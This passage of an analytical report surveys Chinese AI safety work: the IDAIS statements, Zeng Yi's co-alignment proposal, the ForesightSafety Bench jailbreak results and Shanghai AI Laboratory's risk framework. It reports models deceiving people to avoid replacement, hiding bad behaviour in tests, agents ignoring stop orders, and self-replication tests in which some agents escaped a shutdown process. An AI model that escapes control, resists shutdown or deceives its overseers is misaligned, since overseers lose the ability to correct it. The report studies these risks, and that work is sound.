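| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness and proof of safety | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng Yi, two Shanghai AI Laboratory researchers |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and human control | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, two managers from CAICT |
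| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang |

IDAIS has published two versions of the Venice list, and only one includes Zhang. Nobody disputes that he attended.

Chinese participation grew after the first meeting. Four of the 19 people who signed in 2023 worked in China. In Shanghai, 15 of 32 did, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and six of those 15 were from Tsinghua. Part of the increase is due to the location, since a meeting in China attracts more Chinese participants, but the range of employers also widened. Even the two managers from CAICT, a ministry institute, signed a text saying that some AI systems already tend to undermine human control.

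The 2023 signers thought AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres and to require registration of any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that a model would not cross agreed red lines. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to shut down every copy.

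In Beijing the signers proposed that some of those red lines prohibit systems that can autonomously copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, as well as systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In Venice they turned to what should happen when prevention fails or when countries do not trust one another. They proposed agreements for responding to AI emergencies, and research on ways to check whether a developer's or a government's safety claims are true. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls on states to encourage AI safety institutes.

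The Shanghai signers again called for red lines, but this time asked for "verifiable" ones and for an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also asked governments to require safety testing and monitoring before and after release. Jin wrongly describes the Shanghai text as the first global call for keeping AI under human control and in line with human values. Yao and Zhang had signed a request for much the same thing in 2023.

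In both Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, but this is the organisers' own account, and officials can express enthusiasm in a meeting without committing to anything. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, goes further in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), stating that the Oxford and Beijing texts informed later official negotiations. The timing is consistent with this, since the governments met in Geneva two months after the Beijing meeting, but it does not show which ideas, if any, the negotiators took from the scientists.

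### What the signers agreed to in London

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The participants focused on attacks by people. They predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and said some damage was now likely because governments had been slow to prepare. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

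Yao and Zhang took on no obligations by signing, because the declaration only makes recommendations to governments and developers. But they endorsed some demanding rules, which would affect Chinese companies if Beijing adopted them. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability at which a model must be tested before release, and at which its wider release may have to wait. The signers wanted a "legal compact" for this because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. For the most dangerous models, developers would check users' identities and give trusted defenders access first, so that the defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

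The biological recommendations would similarly give authorities early access to models that might substantially help with dangerous pathogens, under a tiered system like laboratory biosafety levels. The signers' most immediate request was mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. This check would work regardless of which AI model the customer had used.

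The signers' position on open models was closer to Bengio's than to Fu's. They pointed out that nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, which made testing and delay especially important, and that users routinely get around the safeguards in such models. They did not propose a ban, but recommended that developers remove the most dangerous biological information from the training data. They admitted that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge until better protection exists.

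They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and recommended that each leading AI country develop its own capacity to test models. They also appealed to governments that care mostly about growth, pointing out that the Chernobyl disaster had set back the whole nuclear industry. After a serious AI catastrophe, they argued, the public could lose its trust in AI and the technology's benefits could be wasted.

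Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the declaration in English and Chinese. The recommendations match, but the English text lists trillions of dollars and millions of lives as at risk, while the official Chinese translation lists hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese figure is lower for money but higher for lives, so the discrepancy looks like careless translation rather than an attempt to soften the warning.

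The London text mentions loss of control only briefly, when it says the current trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning about this and other broader risks. Loss of control had been among the signers' main concerns in 2023. The change may simply reflect what was most urgent in the spring of 2026. It also brought the scientists closer to subjects the two governments were willing to discuss. A month later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the planned US-China talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

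### The talks with Brookings and the proposals of May 2026

Fu's centre has its own Track II dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The participants focus mostly on how AI affects relations between armed states, whereas the IDAIS scientists start from the technology. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass of Brookings and R. David Edelman drew on seven years of such talks, which suggests that the talks began around 2019. The two discussed AI-enabled cyber and biological risks and the prospects for new talks between the US and Chinese governments.

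The dialogue began several years before the governments first held AI talks and continued after those talks stopped. Its main value is probably that people who have met for years can compare positions when officials are not speaking. Some of its American members also hoped to prepare the way for official talks. In April 2024, a month before the Geneva meeting, Hass and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, published an article on laying the groundwork for a US-China AI dialogue.

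Two scholars at the centre made proposals around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, which Concordia AI's newsletter summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argued that the idea of an AI race hides how connected the two countries' AI development is, gives developers the wrong incentives on safety and increases mistrust. She worried about non-state actors with new cyber and biological abilities, and about a malfunction that one government might mistake for a deliberate attack by the other.

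Xiao considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and looked for narrow subjects on which both countries face the same risk. Experts could compare methods of testing models and agree on terms. The two governments could run joint or parallel exercises for responding to an AI emergency and set up a way to communicate about incidents. The exercises seem particularly useful against the mistaken attack that Xiao described, because officials would learn in advance what they would need to ask each other.

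Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed building on the two presidents' 2024 agreement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He suggested bringing in Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations, and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Sun did not think a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was realistic, so he wanted China and the United States to agree on which uses were unacceptable. His red lines would limit what armed forces do with AI, which is more modest than the Beijing statement's call to prohibit certain AI systems altogether.

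### How the scientists and diplomats differ

Yao and Zhang tend to ask what an AI system can do and whether anyone can show that it is safe. Their proposals therefore mainly concern developers, and cover tests, proof of safety, research budgets and shutdown. Fu, Xiao and Sun pay more attention to what governments will do, including how they might misread an accident or use safety as an argument in their rivalry. Better relations between governments would help with those problems even if the technology stayed just as dangerous, but would not provide the theoretical guarantees that Yao finds lacking. Xue is in between, since he fears self-improving machines as the scientists do, but looks to the United Nations and Chinese diplomacy for an answer.

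The two approaches can also conflict. A scholar at Fu's centre argued in China Daily (2025) that the world did not need one comprehensive agreement on AI and would learn more from rival models of governance that work in practice. On this view, it is healthy for countries to compete over how to define AI risk. Two months earlier, the Shanghai signers, including Fu, had asked for global red lines that an international body could verify. Such a body could hardly check whether a country had crossed a line if each country defined the risk for itself.

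Tsinghua's scholars differ in emphasis but do not form two separate camps. Fu signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements alongside the computer scientists, and Sun listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks that China and the United States should assess together. The warning about misuse by terrorists and criminals that Yao and Zhang signed in April 2026 is almost the same as the one Xiao published in May.

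## Zeng Yi and the Beijing research institutes

Zeng Yi signed the first three IDAIS statements alongside the Tsinghua scientists, and he too regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. His research on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has led him to the unusual view that a superintelligent machine will be reasonably safe only if it cares about people, whereas Yao is concerned about the lack of theoretical guarantees about what a machine will do.

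### Zeng at the United Nations

Much of Zeng's international work has been for the United Nations. He gave the Security Council his 2023 briefing on extinction and served on the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts that wrote the report *Governing AI for Humanity*. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as an expert for UNESCO on AI ethics and for the World Health Organization on AI in health. These expert groups can only advise, but through them Zeng reached governments that have no AI industry of their own and little involvement in IDAIS.

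*Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024) called for a global framework with the UN as the "main channel", and for countries to prepare together for catastrophic or existential risks while dealing with current ones. This was a safe position for Zeng because the foreign ministry also prefers the UN, though his years in UN bodies would explain his view just as well. He also speaks outside the UN. Xue's institute, I-AIIG (2026), reported that he joined Xue in April 2026 on a panel about existential risk on Capitol Hill in Washington.

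### A machine with a sense of self

The usual Western approach to alignment relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. This fails once people can no longer judge the answers. Researchers have therefore tried giving human supervisors help from other AI systems, and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) doubt that either approach will work on a superintelligence. A stronger model may deceive the weaker model training it, or may have no incentive to keep learning from it.

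Zeng and colleagues would rather give the machine a motive of its own. It would first acquire a sense of self, including a memory of its own experience and awareness of how its actions affect others. It would then learn to infer what others think and want (theory of mind) and to respond to their feelings as if they were its own. The researchers expect moral intuition to develop from this, followed by moral reasoning. They draw on the evolution of mammals, which first cared for their offspring and later extended that care to mates, kin and larger groups. Developers would have to begin early, while people can still control AI.

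They draw on the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming to explain what is wrong with present systems. On their reading, an untrained AI contains neither good nor evil, and training on human data puts both into it. Human feedback is supposed to teach it to tell the two apart. They argue that it can't really know the difference without understanding, and can't understand anything without a self.

Zeng and colleagues would also keep humans in control, with people making the final decisions and automated tests checking for places where a model's values diverge from human ones. Their proposal departs more from the usual approach by requiring human values to change too. They expect a superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and they want people and machines to work out shared values together.

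A machine with a sense of self may want to protect itself. The paper concedes that a machine with a good theory of mind could use it to deceive and manipulate people, and relies partly on human oversight to prevent this, even though its argument starts from the premise that oversight will fail against a superintelligence. Shared values cause a further problem, because if the machine helps choose the standard it must meet, people lose an independent way to check it.

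The evidence is thin so far. The paper contains no experiments. The supporting studies it cites, by some of the same researchers, involve simple agents that put others' interests above their own when the two conflict. Zeng and colleagues admit that nothing would guarantee harmony with a superintelligence. Their view is also not the standard one in China. According to Logogram, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has speculated that full alignment would require self-awareness, but he considers it unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble ours. Some Western researchers, however, also work on artificial empathy, and Zeng cites them.

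Zeng gave a mass audience a simpler version of his argument in a January 2026 interview with *People's Daily*. He said that safety must be the "first principle" in developing superintelligence, and that developers should not lower a model's guardrails for fear of weakening its abilities. He wanted an international body that could carry out decisions, and he preferred slowing down a little to rushing into an irreversible disaster.

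A month later, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presented excerpts in English. The editors left out Zeng's examples of language models that deceived people to avoid replacement and hid bad behaviour during tests, as well as his statement that the core risk is failed alignment and loss of control. The Chinese text places a special duty of restraint on developed countries with advanced technology, while the English places it on all countries with advanced AI, which would include China. Chinese readers therefore got a stronger warning about the technology, but one that put more of the responsibility on the West.

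### Beijing-AISI

Zeng is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University whose head works with Zeng. As an economic agency, the bureau has an interest in the growth of the city's AI companies, and the institute's stated mission is to support innovation as well as make AI safe. Singer and colleagues compare it to an AI safety institute for a single city, although Beijing ranks as a province. Beijing-AISI describes its work as monitoring, evaluation, safeguards, ethics and governance. It is also trying to build safe foundation models with partners.

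The institute overlaps heavily with Zeng's other organisations. He directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which the Institute of Automation runs with Peking University and Beijing Normal University, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. He also founded a Center for Long-term AI. On Beijing-AISI's main evaluation paper, Zeng lists five affiliations and most of his co-authors list at least three, so the number of institutes doesn't show how many people are involved. The paper on co-alignment acknowledges a Beijing science and technology grant, so the city also funds some of their research.

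Tong, Zhao and colleagues published that evaluation paper, *ForesightSafety Bench*, in February 2026. They tested 22 language models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen. They divided safety into 20 areas and 94 specific risks. Seven areas cover basic matters such as privacy, illegal use and hate, and eight cover particular industries. The other five cover robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic risks such as self-replication and loss of control. The team tested each model with ordinary prompts and then with five kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts that try to get a model past its safeguards.

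An overall safety ranking of 18 models put the Claude models first, with DeepSeek and GPT close behind. Gemini and Llama were less consistent. Llama did well when testers asked for harmful content directly, but under jailbreaks its failure rate rose several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude, while Claude's sometimes fell.

Nearly all the models did well on basic and industrial safety but much worse on autonomous action, science, robots, social behaviour and existential risks. Some agents kept pursuing a goal after a person told them to stop, and models deceived other players in games without being told to. Tong and colleagues think developers have had longer to train models against the familiar risks, and that many safeguards respond more to forbidden words than to the user's intent.

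They also found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2, which they take as support for a trade-off between reasoning and safety. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, since the developer may have done less safety training on Speciale. The study is still notable because a city-backed institute published an unflattering result about a celebrated Chinese company and ranked an American company's models first.

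The ranking measures how often a model behaves unsafely, not how much harm it could do. A weak model that complies with every request would score worse than a powerful one that nearly always refuses, even if the powerful model's rare failures were far more dangerous. Someone deciding whether to release a model would need to know both how often it fails and how much harm it could do.

### The World Internet Conference framework

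In December 2025 the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's state-run internet conference in Wuzhen, published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*. Zeng led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT, and from universities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. But the members of the writing group all came from Zeng's institutes, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference's staff.

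For the gravest risks, the framework has four main proposals:

- Governments would agree to act jointly against loss of control, and set requirements for AI in sensitive fields such as nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology.
- All countries could take part in monitoring frontier models and testing their capabilities.
- International rules would cover computing power, data and open-source algorithms.
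- In an emergency, governments would together suspend dangerous research, restrict money and technology, or halt the use of a system.

A new UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly would coordinate this. International conventions could gradually create binding duties for states. Zeng and his co-authors match their proposals with existing institutions. For example, monitoring of models would draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections.

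The framework's precedent for emergencies is the committee that the World Health Organization convenes during disease outbreaks. It is a poor match because the committee only gives advice, while stopping a company's research would require authority over the company or its government. The framework also sets no threshold for how serious a risk must be to justify a halt.

Its politics are close to Beijing's. It gives the UN the central role, praises China's governance proposals and attributes export controls to a "zero-sum game mindset". But an emergency halt would apply to Chinese developers too, and employees of several, including MiniMax, contributed to the project.

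The same two people led a follow-up, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin joined as contributors, and Zeng's university affiliation was by then Renmin University. The team assessed 24 countries' preparedness for frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This is a problem for the 2025 framework because unreported incidents make it difficult for governments to coordinate a response.

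The follow-up treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and describes the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe as not well enough understood. It still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the option of a shutdown. Its tone is much milder than that of Zeng's January interview, probably because it had to be acceptable to dozens of contributors.

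### Huang Tiejun and the Beijing Academy of AI

BAAI, which the US government put on a trade blacklist in March 2025, both builds AI models and discusses their risks. It was among the first Chinese organisations to develop large language models, with its Wudao series, and it trains people who go on to work elsewhere in the field. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has been writing about machines that surpass people for longer than most scientists in the international dialogues have.

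In 2015 Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevented a machine from matching or exceeding the human brain, because engineers could in principle reproduce the brain physically or in simulation. He hoped such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity might merge into it. He admitted he might be too optimistic. His forecasts for human-level AI have stayed around 2045, according to Logogram.

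Huang and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of AGI safety in 2021. They attributed the danger to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and what they called the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds the paper muddled, with some reason. Huang and his colleagues propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then say that recreating those values with them would be extremely difficult.

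He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he was arguing that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. The two positions are compatible if developers use a pause to work on defences, but his emphasis had clearly shifted towards defence. Huang has also called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. Logogram notes that his own institute, BAAI, has not been a major producer of safety research, which supports his doubt.

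BAAI's annual conference has mattered more to the safety discussion. At the June 2024 conference, panellists responding to Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who founded the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute. Singer and colleagues found no earlier indication that China might set one up.

### The contest of 2024

Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that same month. Some took the Third Plenum's *anquan* goal in July as a sign that the leadership might back a Chinese AI safety institute. Rumours spread over the following months while Chinese experts debated who should lead it and what form it should take. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that purported to represent such an institute. Singer and colleagues concluded that several groups were trying to become the institute, though none seems to have said so publicly.

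In October, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, by two of the same researchers (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), gave foreign institutes a shortlist of possible Chinese partners. It credited CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI with all three core functions of a safety institute: technical research and testing, standards, and international cooperation. It included TC260 only for standards and Xue's institute at Tsinghua only for international cooperation. Beijing-AISI was not on the shortlist.

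None of the contenders was an obvious choice. Zeng had UN connections, but his only institutional backing was a new city institute. BAAI ran a famous conference and built its own models but did little safety research. Tsinghua had the best access to officials, but Xue's institute worked on policy and did not test models. Because CnAISDA was a network, the government never had to choose among them.

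In September 2024, five months before CnAISDA launched, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Somebody had therefore chosen the name, and probably the idea of a network, while the rival groups still seemed to be competing. It is unclear whether the plan was Zeng's or one that others had already agreed on.

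## Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory was on the same 2024 shortlist. Logogram counts it among the most active Chinese organisations in AI safety research and credits it with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its researchers have tried to define the red lines that Tsinghua's professors have called for in signed statements, and to find out whether particular models, including American ones, have crossed them.

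### A laboratory that builds models and tests them

The laboratory was part of Shanghai's plans for an AI industry from its first day. Gong Zheng, then the city's acting mayor, unveiled it at WAIC in July 2020. The ceremony also included investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, among them eight AI investment funds and 36 industrial projects, as He (2020) reported in *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*.

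Shanghai AI Laboratory describes itself as a national-level "new-type research institute", a Chinese category for state-backed research bodies with more freedom over management and money than older state institutes. Its funding is unclear. According to LabIndex's *PJLab*, an unsigned web profile, the city government founded it with two Shanghai universities and the AI company SenseTime, and a Shanghai AI fund subsidises it heavily. The acting mayor's role at the launch fits this account. The profile also gives an unsourced annual budget of 5 to 8 billion yuan, which is little better than a guess.

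The laboratory develops its own language models, the InternLM series, and maintains OpenCompass, an open-source platform for comparing models. It also tests other organisations' systems. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), a promotional article from the state news agency, reports that the laboratory's platform had tested nearly a hundred models by August 2025, and that over 200 Shanghai companies had received safety training. Students from three local universities were searching for questions that cause models to make errors, such as one about the geography of a nonexistent desert. The laboratory had also led the creation, with more than 30 hospitals, of a centre for checking medical models. Most of this work is ordinary quality control, which companies and hospitals need regardless of their views on catastrophic risk.

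A more recent product, the SafeClaw platform, deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. In the spring of 2026, Chinese businesses were eager to install these agents, which they nicknamed "lobsters", but worried about cost and safety. Yang Chao, a researcher at the laboratory, compared SafeClaw to a high-walled tank in which the lobsters work in an interview with Xinmin Weekly (2026). A "digital safety officer" monitors each agent for risky actions or leaks of sensitive data and sends the agent warnings as it works.

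### WAIC as a meeting place

Shanghai, where the laboratory is based, also hosts China's main AI conference, WAIC. The NDRC and other central bodies run it with the Shanghai government, according to Fudan University. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 conference noted that Premier Li Qiang had opened it for the second year running and that no official of his rank had attended before 2024.

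The laboratory co-organised that year's plenary session on scientific frontiers with a district government and an academic alliance. A vice-minister of science, a vice-mayor and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, spoke there. CnAISDA organised the other plenary, the conference's first flagship session to focus on safety. Zhou also joined Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell on a panel at the main forum.

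Much of WAIC's value to the international dialogue comes from who is in Shanghai at the time. The fourth IDAIS meeting ended there on 25 July 2025, the day before the conference opened. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known voices on AI risk, attended both on what was apparently his first visit to China. He also met a vice-minister of science and Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summaries of those meetings mention safety only in general terms, so they do not show whether Hinton raised loss of control, which he had discussed at length in his public speeches.

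The conference is primarily a trade and diplomatic event, and safety is a modest part of it. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, out of more than a hundred, compared with 15 the year before, although the subject was more prominent in 2025. A ministerial meeting with over 30 other countries and international organisations produced no immediate results.

Zhou spoke at the safety forum that Concordia AI hosted at WAIC in 2024, along with Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, and again at Concordia's 2026 forum. He also gave a talk at the Venice meeting of IDAIS in 2024. His colleague Lu Chaochao joined a discussion of risk assessment at the Singapore conference in April 2025.

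The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July (DigiChina, *Forum*). It was the first that Xi attended in person, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026). Smaller meetings again took place around the public programme, including a closed-door evening that CnAISDA held on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. It covered evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and of how to protect critical infrastructure from frontier models.

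### The AI-45° Law

Zhou first presented his "AI-45° Law" at WAIC in July 2024. He and three colleagues set it out that December in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). On their graph of safety against capability, a 45-degree line represents balanced growth, in which safety improves as fast as capability. Developers may stray a little from the line, but only within a certain range. Yang and colleagues present the "law" as a rule for developers to follow rather than an observed pattern.

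A point below the line represents AI whose capability has outgrown its safety. Yang and colleagues think the whole field is now below the line, and they call the result "crippled AI". They blame developers for looking for weaknesses only after building a model, and for relying on defences that work against only one kind of threat or in only one kind of system.

The paper places the red lines, which it takes from the IDAIS statement from Beijing, towards the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. A yellow line gives earlier warning. A model that has not reached the yellow line needs only basic tests, while one past it needs stricter safeguards and stronger evidence of safety.

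The most serious gap in the picture is that it has no common unit for safety and capability. An angle of 45 degrees means that safety rises by one unit for each unit of capability, which is meaningless until someone defines the size of each unit. Suppose a model gains 10 points on a capability exam and 10 points on a safety exam, so that its progress follows the 45-degree line. If the examiners now mark the safety exam out of 10 instead of 100, the same model gains only one point for safety, and its path rises at less than 6 degrees.

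Yang and colleagues also conflate a developer's rate of progress with the level it has reached. They say that capability and safety should improve at the same rate, but they define danger by a model's position relative to the line. If a developer with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 30 raised both by 20, its progress would be balanced, but its safety score would still be 30 points below its capability score. To get back to the line, it would have to improve safety faster than capability for a while, or pause capability gains until safety caught up.

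Safety also has several aspects. A model may refuse nearly all requests for help with weapons and still deceive its users, and the graph has no rule for combining these behaviors into one value on the vertical axis. It also sets no fixed minimum for safety. A very capable system could sit exactly on the line and still be too dangerous to release, because even a rare failure could do enormous harm.

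Xinhua Silk Road adds that AI should not stay above the line for long either, since too much emphasis on safety would hold back development and industrial use. This may help explain why officials like the idea. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the NDRC, praised the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The goal of advancing growth and safety together suits an economic planning agency.

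To put the law into practice, Yang and colleagues proposed a "causal ladder" of three layers, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning. In the first layer, developers train a model on examples of good behaviour. In the second, people can inspect and intervene in the model's reasoning, and their feedback corrects the model. In the third, the model reflects on its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Yang and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released a few months earlier, had reached a basic form of the third layer.

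Logogram finds some of the ladder's sorting odd. Human feedback is in the second layer and "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data, is in the first, although developers often do both through similar further training. Several items, such as ways to read a model's internal workings, are research aims that no one can yet rely on. The ladder is therefore more useful as a list of subjects to study than as a plan for safe AI.

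### The risk framework of July 2025

The laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at WAIC in 2025. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. The procedure covers six tasks: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

The first task is to sort the risks by where the threat comes from. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's project page, gives four kinds:

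- Misuse by malicious outsiders.
- Loss of control, through a model's active resistance or a gradual decline in human oversight.
- Accidents, in which an operator or a model makes a mistake in a critical system and the failure spreads.
- Systemic risks, in which society's institutions fail to keep up with widespread use of AI.

Developers then work out how each threat could lead to harm. The laboratory calls this E-T-C analysis, after the deployment environment (where the model runs and what it can reach), the threat source (whoever or whatever would cause the harm, which may be a criminal or the model itself) and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen). The same model can be fairly safe in one environment and dangerous in another, so developers cannot judge its risk from a capability test alone.

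The analysis produces the two thresholds. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to such an outcome, and works as an early warning. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's report on the first tests, explains how the thresholds divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model in the normal way and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

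These lines are more useful than the ones in the 2024 paper because they do not depend on the graph. A tester does not need to measure safety in the same units as capability to find out whether a model can carry out a particular dangerous scenario. The framework cites the 45-degree law as its guide but would work without that law.

### Self-replication, from scenario to zone

Self-replication, in which an AI agent installs a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, shows how the parts fit together. If a company uses an agent to look after its servers, the environment is the group of connected computers on which the agent has permission to start new programs. The threat source is the model's own tendency to escape control. The enabling capability is the ability to copy the model's weights, its software and everything else it needs to run.

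All three have to be present. An agent poses little danger of spreading copies of itself unless it has both the skill to make them and access to other machines. The red line would be roughly the point where copies had spread so widely that nobody could find and stop them all. The yellow line would come much earlier, for example when a model makes a working copy of itself without permission in a controlled test.

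The laboratory ran such tests in 2025 and placed most models in the green zone and several reasoning models in the yellow zone. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, which probably helps with a task this long. The framework points developers of yellow-zone models to stronger safeguards, and an obvious one would be to limit the agent's access to servers.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test with 21 variants of older models. Each agent had to keep a service running while an outside process kept shutting down its copies. The agent could add copies in the same place, where the process would remove them, or start an independent copy elsewhere. Most models understood the situation and tried to act, but few escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet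 4 in 40 per cent. A Qwen model made copies in 80 per cent of trials and a Mistral model in all of them, but neither ever made one beyond the process's reach.

Liu and colleagues see the escapes as evidence that threats to an agent's survival change its behaviour. At least some of the escapes have a simpler explanation. The agent's job was to keep the service available, and making an independent copy was the way to do that, so the most successful model was also the one that did its job best. The test is good evidence that a model can escape, but weaker evidence that it wants to survive or would copy itself without being given a reason.

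### What the 2025 tests found

The laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the rest from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory used Inspect, an open-source testing tool from Britain's AI safety institute, for some of the work. None of the models crossed a red line.

| Risk area | What the tests looked at | Result in July 2025 |
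|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving security challenges, and carrying an attack through from weakness to working exploit | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusal of improper requests, and finding errors in laboratory procedures | Most models might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or of other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
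| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, and deliberate underperformance in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Whether a model secretly pursues a different aim from the one its developers set | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
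| Collusion | Groups of agents that commit fraud together | No zone |

The biological and chemical result is the least certain. The researchers could not rule out the yellow zone, but said they would need a more detailed study of the threats before claiming more. Making a weapon takes more than knowing hazardous facts, and a test of knowledge cannot show how close a model is to being able to do it. The laboratory assigns no zone to collusion because it classes it as a systemic risk, which depends on the society around the agents as well as on what the models can do.

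In the laboratory's test for AI research and development, a green result means the researchers saw too little sign of a model secretly working against its developers' goals to raise an alarm. It does not mean the model would be bad at AI research, so it does not rule out the danger that Xue Lan and others fear, which is AI that improves itself without human engineers.

Although the zone results in 2025 were reassuring, newer models had gradually lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. If this trend continued, later results would be less reassuring, even on the same tests.

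The seven areas tested cover misuse, loss of control and systemic risks, but not accidents. None of the laboratory's own models is on the list of 18, or on the list of 13 newer models in version 1.5. The laboratory thus avoids the awkwardness of assessing its own models, but it has not shown in these reports how they would perform.

### What changed in version 1.5

Version 1.5 came out in February 2026 and covers models available by the end of January. The 13 new models include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The Chinese models now come from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and ByteDance as well as Alibaba. Liu and colleagues updated five areas, but not biological and chemical risks or collusion. They wanted to keep up with better models, the spread of agents and the growing use of open models. By late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter,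 a service that gives access to many models.

The update focuses on specific weaknesses and possible remedies. Its summary of findings does not place any model in a green, yellow or red zone, so it is hard to tell whether the new models were closer to a red line than those of 2025. Liu and colleagues say only that current risks are manageable and call for more rigorous monitoring.

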